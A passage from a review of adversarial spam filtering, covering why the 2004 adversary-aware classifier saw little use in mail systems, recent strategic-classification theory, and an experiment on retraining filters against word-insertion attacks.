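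The defender provably loses nothing by considering only threshold rules, which raise an alarm when the observed behaviour would bring an attacker more than a certain reward. With eight possible behaviours, there are nine such rules, compared with 256 possible classifiers. In most cases the defender has to pick the threshold at random, because an attacker who knew it would stay just below it. The attacker also randomises, but only among the most rewarding attacks, choosing each in proportion to how often ordinary users behave that way.

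This model assumes that the attacker keeps the reward even when detected, so by their own account it does not fit spam filtering. Fake news and malicious apps fit because they earn money before anyone removes them, but a message in the spam folder sells nothing. Their proofs therefore don't apply to the lecturer's mailbox, although its equilibrium looks much the same. The filter most often blocks the versions of the "offer" message that are easiest to produce, and the three disguised versions appear in spam in the same proportions as in legitimate mail. This suggests that a filter that has to withstand a fully informed spammer should be partly random. A mail provider would then sometimes treat two identical messages differently, which may be difficult to explain to the person whose message it blocked.

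### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory on repeated play mostly concerns strategic classification, where people change their features to get a favourable decision, such as a loan approval. In the online version, people arrive one at a time, and the decision-maker sees each person's altered features before deciding. The decision-maker then learns the person's true class and may change the classifier. Honest applicants can also alter their features, unlike in the 2004 model.

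Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, ask whether it helps to keep the current classifier secret. The agents being classified know only the earlier classifiers and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each classifier counts γ times as much as the one that came after it. They respond mainly to the most recent of these when γ is close to 0, much like the spammer in the repeated experiment of 2004, and give all earlier rounds nearly equal weight when γ is close to 1.

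In the worst case, keeping the classifier secret increases the number of mistakes. Depending on the circumstances, the number rises by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9, or by a factor of k_in, the largest number of originals that could end up as the same altered version. A subject who knows the classifier and has no chance of passing changes nothing, so the decision-maker sees the true features. A subject who has to guess may make a pointless change, and the decision-maker can't tell what the original was. If a spammer can add only "meeting" and "thesis", a message containing both words has four possible originals. With 20 good words to add, there could be over a million.

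This appears to contradict the finding of Biggio and colleagues that uncertainty about the weights prevented nearly half of the increase in missed spam, but the two studies make different assumptions. Biggio's spammer is penalised for each change and gives up when the odds are poor, whereas the subjects of Shao and colleagues can make any permitted change without penalty. Shao's bounds also apply only to learners that don't randomise, and only when some classifier would make no mistakes once everyone had responded to it. No such filter exists for the lecturer, whose legitimate mail includes messages with exactly the same words as spam. So the result refutes the claim that secrecy always helps, but it doesn't show that a mail provider should publish its weights.

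Two papers from 2026 change other parts of the setting. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, the learner draws each classifier at random and shows it to the subject before the subject responds, but whoever chooses the next subject knows only the probabilities. The learner tries to make few mistakes compared with the best fixed classifier, given how subjects would have responded to it. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* follows subjects through increasingly difficult tests, with classifiers that may decline to decide. At each stage subjects can either improve or merely appear to, and the paper looks for sequences of tests that make improving the better choice in the long run. That goal suits a lender or a university better than a spam filter, because a spammer usually has no honest version of the message to work towards.

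None of this solves the repeated game that Dalvi and colleagues left open. In that game, only one class of sender adapts, each change carries its own penalty, and the two classes overlap.

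## Why mail systems made little use of it

There seems to be no public record of a mail system that used the adversary-aware filter. Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, considered several hundred articles and cites the 2004 paper once, as a reference for the general problem of filtering information against an adversary. The review's comparison of thirteen methods on Ling-Spam, the larger of the two collections in the 2004 tests, omits the adversary-aware filter. Cormack also writes that nobody had yet reported results for spam filters with a separate utility for each of the four outcomes, although Dalvi and colleagues had done so in 2004.

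Cormack also describes the free filters SpamAssassin, SpamBayes and Bogofilter, but mentions no step that predicts what a spammer will change. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) reviews a decade of filtering, much of it at Microsoft's Hotmail. It covers machine learning, blacklists, sender authentication and proposals to charge for sending mail, but no filter that predicts the spammer's next move.

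The lack of reports is weak evidence that providers made little use of the method, because they keep the details of their filters secret. Cormack discusses a test of 41 commercial filters in which the tester had to treat each one as a black box. A provider that used the 2004 method would also have a reason to keep quiet about it, since it works only while spammers tailor their messages to the standard filter.

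Open-source filters lack this secrecy, so the method suits them poorly. According to Cormack, spammers routinely install SpamAssassin and test their messages against it. If SpamAssassin had included the 2004 correction, they would have tested against the corrected filter from the start.

None of these sources explains why the method went unused, so most of the reasons have to be inferred. Some developers may not have known about it, since Cormack writes that academics, practitioners and commercial developers had "limited interaction". But some people close to Hotmail certainly knew the method. Dalvi and colleagues thank Lowd for comments on a draft, and Meek worked at Microsoft. The closest thing to a stated reason is an objection Lowd and Meek made a year later. They called it unrealistic to assume, as the method does, that the attacker has complete knowledge and an optimal strategy but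 doesn't know about the filter's adjustments.

### Costs that nobody could look up

The owner's utilities are hard to choose. Cormack notes that there is no obvious way to set the weight of a blocked legitimate message, and that the larger weights in common use had proved less useful. The damage also varies from message to message, but the 2004 model applies the same penalty to losing a frequent flyer programme's advertisement, which hardly matters, and losing a note from one's spouse to come home right away, which might matter a great deal.

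The difficulty of setting the owner's utilities can't by itself explain much of why mail systems made little use of the method. The utilities affect the decision only through the threshold, and anyone who runs a filter has to pick a threshold.

Only the adversary-aware filter requires estimates of the spammer's costs, and Dalvi and colleagues made theirs up. Cormack estimates that spam can be profitable if one recipient in ten thousand, or even fewer, responds. If a sale earned the spammer $20, a delivered message would then be worth about a fifth of a cent. An added word costs almost nothing to send, and if the word is invisible on the screen, it doesn't weaken the sales pitch either.

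As the three-word example showed, a filter's owner can misjudge the general level of costs with little harm, as long as the owner ranks the disguises correctly. But real word costs are probably too small and too similar to give any ranking. A spammer who can add fifty words at almost no cost has no reason to look for the two that cost least.

Some of a spammer's costs have a market price but don't fit the 2004 model, which assigns a separate cost to every change to every message. For example, Goodman and colleagues mention a criminal who rented out hijacked computers for $3 a month each. A spammer who rents one can use it for a very large number of messages.

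### One prediction and many spammers

The adversary-aware filter delivers most spam that differs from the predicted form, including unaltered spam. This weakness is more serious if spammers are hard to predict, and the Hotmail figures suggest that they changed their methods quickly. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail hid letters behind HTML character codes. Filters soon began detecting the codes, and by 2004 the share was 0%. Over the same period, the share of spam that broke up words with HTML comments or other tags rose from 7% to 15%.

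Spammers also had a reason to be unpredictable that the 2004 model leaves out. Many mail systems compare incoming messages with known spam and block close matches. Goodman and colleagues report that spammers randomised their messages to defeat this. In the 2004 model, the spammer gives every copy of an advertisement the same disguise, the one that takes the least effort, but a matching system catches identical copies most easily. A spammer who faces both a classifier and a matching system therefore does better to vary the added words, even if some versions take slightly more effort.

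The method also assumes that spammers respond to its owner's filter, which is plausible for the largest providers but doubtful for almost everyone else. Goodman and colleagues describe spammers who open Hotmail accounts and send test messages until they understand how to beat the filter. Nobody would do that for the lecturer's mailbox. If spam reaches the lecturer with added words, someone probably chose them to get past Hotmail or SpamAssassin, and the lecturer would have to run FindMCC on that filter to predict them.

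Dalvi and colleagues list multiple adversaries as future work and call them a "natural but non-trivial extension". The formula is easy to extend, because the filter's owner can average the spammers' plans, weighted by how much spam each one sends. Having many spammers mainly makes the prediction harder, because the owner would need to know each spammer's costs and share of the spam.

### Clean spam was old spam

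Mail system operators had to train the standard filter on spam that nobody had yet altered to evade filters. By 2004 this meant using old messages, which made poor training data. Goodman and colleagues found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old.

The spam business changed along with the wording of the messages. Cormack writes that in about 1997 most spam came from small traders who advertised their goods openly. By 2008 spam that supported organised crime had overwhelmed the traders' spam, and it often hid its real purpose. In one person's mail, the proportion of spam rose from 82% to 95% between 2004 and 2007, so even the class priors (the assumed proportions of spam and legitimate mail) went out of date.

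Training on recent spam instead undermines the prediction. Once spammers have added "thesis" to most of their messages, a naive Bayes filter trained on those messages treats the word as evidence of spam. FindMCC's output will then never include adding it, so the owner will look for a different disguise while spam using the old one is still arriving. The owner could try to remove the added words from the training data, but that requires knowing which words spammers added, which the filter is meant to detect.

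Neither more data nor a better estimate of costs solves this problem. It is probably among the most important reasons for rejecting the method, although no source names it as one.

### Filters that looked at more than words

The 2004 correction changes one number, the probability that a spam message has exactly the observed combination of words. Many filters never computed that number, including some whose developers called them Bayesian. Lowd and Meek list Bogofilter, SpamAssassin and SpamBayes as using naive Bayes. Cormack says, more specifically, that all three use a technique by Gary Robinson that in effect averages the evidence from single words, and that such filters are "not Bayesian at all". To use the correction, their developers would first have had to replace the core of the filter.

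Better classifiers were also overtaking word-based Bayesian filters. Goodman and colleagues say that logistic regression and support vector machines could halve the amount of spam that got past naive Bayes. At TREC, a series of evaluations supported by the US government, Cormack ran a spam track in which new filters processed large mail collections in order of arrival. One measure was how often a filter gave a random legitimate message a higher spam score than a random spam message. On the public collection from 2005, this happened 0.048% of the time for Bogofilter and 0.009% for a support vector machine that looked at sequences of four characters. Filters based on data compression also did well. They estimate the probability that a message is spam, but the effect of an added word depends on the surrounding text, so FindMCC could not simply add up the gains.

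Many filters used much more than the text. SpamAssassin came with about 800 tests, each worth a number of points, and normally classified a message as spam if its total exceeded 5. In an example from Cormack, a message that linked to a site with a misspelt version of Western Union's name scored 10.2 points, 7.1 of them because the link was on two blacklists. The word-based test put the probability of spam at 52%, which added no points. Adding good words might have lowered that test's result, but the link would still have been on both blacklists, and the spammer needed the link.

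Filters could also use the sender's IP address as evidence, which spammers could not hide by changing a message's words. CRN's *Surviving the Spam Storm*, a trade-press article, reports that when Gmail users marked a message as spam, Google counted it against the reputation of the sending address. Spammers responded by switching addresses. According to Goodman and colleagues, some bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address in the hour or so before blacklists added it.

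The 2004 framework can include addresses and links, because a feature can be anything the filter measures and the spammer can change. Dalvi and colleagues also suggested letting people add new features in each round. But they tested only words, on Ling-Spam, a collection with no HTML and no headers except the subject line, which makes it a poor test of complete filters. When Cormack and a colleague ran four real filters on it, SpamAssassin missed 95.4% of the spam and Bogofilter missed 59.5%. Another, CRM114, blocked more than half of the legitimate mail. Bogofilter performed competitively once the messages were in a suitable format, so the format was partly responsible for the failures. Still, a mail administrator could not have concluded from the 2004 results that the correction would improve a filter that read headers, links and formatting.

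### Was it too slow?

A large mail service can afford to run the 2004 filter, which took less than 5 milliseconds per message on average in all three kinds of attack. Goodman and colleagues say that a large service such as Hotmail might be sent more than a billion spam messages a day. At 5 milliseconds each, a billion messages would keep 58 processors of the kind Dalvi and colleagues used busy all day.

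The estimate may be too low, because the 2004 tests used two small collections and a selected vocabulary. The Hotmail filters that Lowd and Meek attacked had almost 290,000 features, and a longer word list gives FindMCC more changes to check. But if changing any word carries the same penalty for the spammer, the owner can sort the list once and reuse it for all messages.

Speed is the least convincing of the proposed reasons, because methods slower than the 2004 filter still attracted interest. One of the best filters in the 2007 TREC evaluation, a faster version of a support vector machine, needed a fraction of a second per message. Cormack thinks that even a two-second delay might be acceptable on a server with 100 users, though perhaps not on one with 100,000. Goodman and colleagues considered reading the text in images too slow for a mail server, and thought processing complex HTML took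 too much computation, but the 2004 filter was nowhere near that slow.

### Retraining on the attacked messages

A provider that wanted protection against added words had a simpler option, which was to retrain its filter. Lowd and Meek tested this on the two filters they had attacked, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. They randomly split 10,000 Hotmail messages from the first week of May 2004 into two halves, one for retraining and one for testing.

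In the retraining half, they repeated their word-insertion attack, using words from either the quick search or the search for the strongest words. If a message was still blocked after 100 added words, they restored the original message. They stopped adding words as soon as a message got through, which made the test harder for the filter by leaving it fewer added words to learn from.

They then added the 5,000 messages to the 500,000 they had first trained the filters on. Such a small addition would hardly have changed the weights, so they made up to 100 copies of each new message. The table shows how much more or less spam each filter blocked in the other half than the original filter did when nobody attacked it.

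| Filter | Word list | Attacked spam, before retraining | Attacked spam, after retraining | Unaltered spam, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive Bayes | quick search | −62.52% | +0.02% | +0.02% |
| naive Bayes | strongest words | −87.22% | +1.38% | +1.38% |
| maximum entropy | quick search | −99.76% | +0.30% | +0.60% |
| maximum entropy | strongest words | −99.94% | −0.15% | +0.90% |

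Retraining removed almost all of the loss. Just as important, the retrained filters also caught spam without added words (last column), which is where the adversary-aware filter fails. The owner needed only correctly labeled examples of the attack, not an estimate of the spammer's costs or clean training data.

The lecturer's filter shows why this works. If the lecturer retrains it on equal parts of original and attacked spam, "thesis" gets the weight of +0.27 mentioned earlier. The log odds are then 2.58 for "offer" alone and 2.99 for "offer, thesis". Both exceed the threshold of 1.70, so the filter blocks the advertisement whether or not the spammer adds the word.

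It now also blocks 5% of legitimate mail, compared with 1.5% for the adversary-aware filter. Its average utility is 0.49 whether the spammer adds "thesis" or changes nothing. The adversary-aware filter scores 0.68 in the first case and −0.07 in the second. If these are the only two possibilities, it is the better choice only when the lecturer is at least 74% sure that the spammer will add "thesis". Neither filter stops a spammer who adds "meeting" instead.

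### Whether the filter can keep up

Retraining helps only if the owner can do it faster than spammers find new words. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that the owner can. Figures from Hotmail make this plausible for a large provider. Hotmail's first filter learned from the mail of 20 people and then went many months without an update. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message, and Microsoft could train a new filter on over a million messages in about an hour. But Goodman and colleagues recall that spammers adapted within a week of deployment to techniques that had worked well on historical mail.

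The labels can also arrive late or not at all. In the TREC evaluations, filters did worse when simulated users read their mail only now and then, and much worse when only some of the recipients gave any feedback. A small office with few people to report spam would have more trouble keeping up than Hotmail did.

Lowd and Meek call their experiment preliminary, and it has two weaknesses that make retraining look more effective. They chose the number of copies that gave the best results on the test messages. They also never let the spammer search for new words after the retraining, so the attack used words that the filter had just been trained to discount. The 2004 experiment is similarly limited because its main tests end after the filter responds to the spammer. The results show that a filter can recover from a word list used in its retraining, but not how long the spammer would need to find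 another.

Lowd and Meek tried or considered other defences and found none as good. Keeping the maximum entropy filter's weights smaller forced the spammer to add 60% to 100% more words, but the filter remained easier to attack than naive Bayes. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but the spammer could then paste in ordinary paragraphs containing those words.

Google's public statements fit the same approach. On an undated page, Google tells Gmail users that its system "quickly learns" when they report a message as spam. *The War Against Spam*, a 2007 paper from Google by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes spam filtering as a success of machine learning and says that users rarely feel the need to check their spam folders for lost mail. Google has an interest in saying so, but Cormack's review of laboratory tests also found that good filters missed about 2% of spam and blocked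 about 0.2% of legitimate mail. With results like these, a provider had little reason to adopt a method that could fail badly whenever it wrongly predicted a spammer's changes.

### What research kept

Researchers made more use of how Dalvi and colleagues formulated the problem, and Cormack cites the paper for that formulation. It assigns a cost to every change and a utility to every outcome, and it does not depend on naive Bayes or on words.

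Biggio and colleagues used the formulation to calculate how much a spammer loses from uncertainty. Naveiro and colleagues kept it but dropped the assumption that each side knows the other's parameters. Later game-based methods changed who moves first, but most still penalize the attacker for each change.

Dalvi and colleagues had hoped to apply their method to fraud and computer intrusion too. The time or money needed for a change may be easier to estimate in such areas than it is for words added to an email. Allagan and colleagues could measure changes to a phishing website by the time they would take, and the study of Lending Club applications assigned a dollar cost to each false improvement to a borrower's finances.
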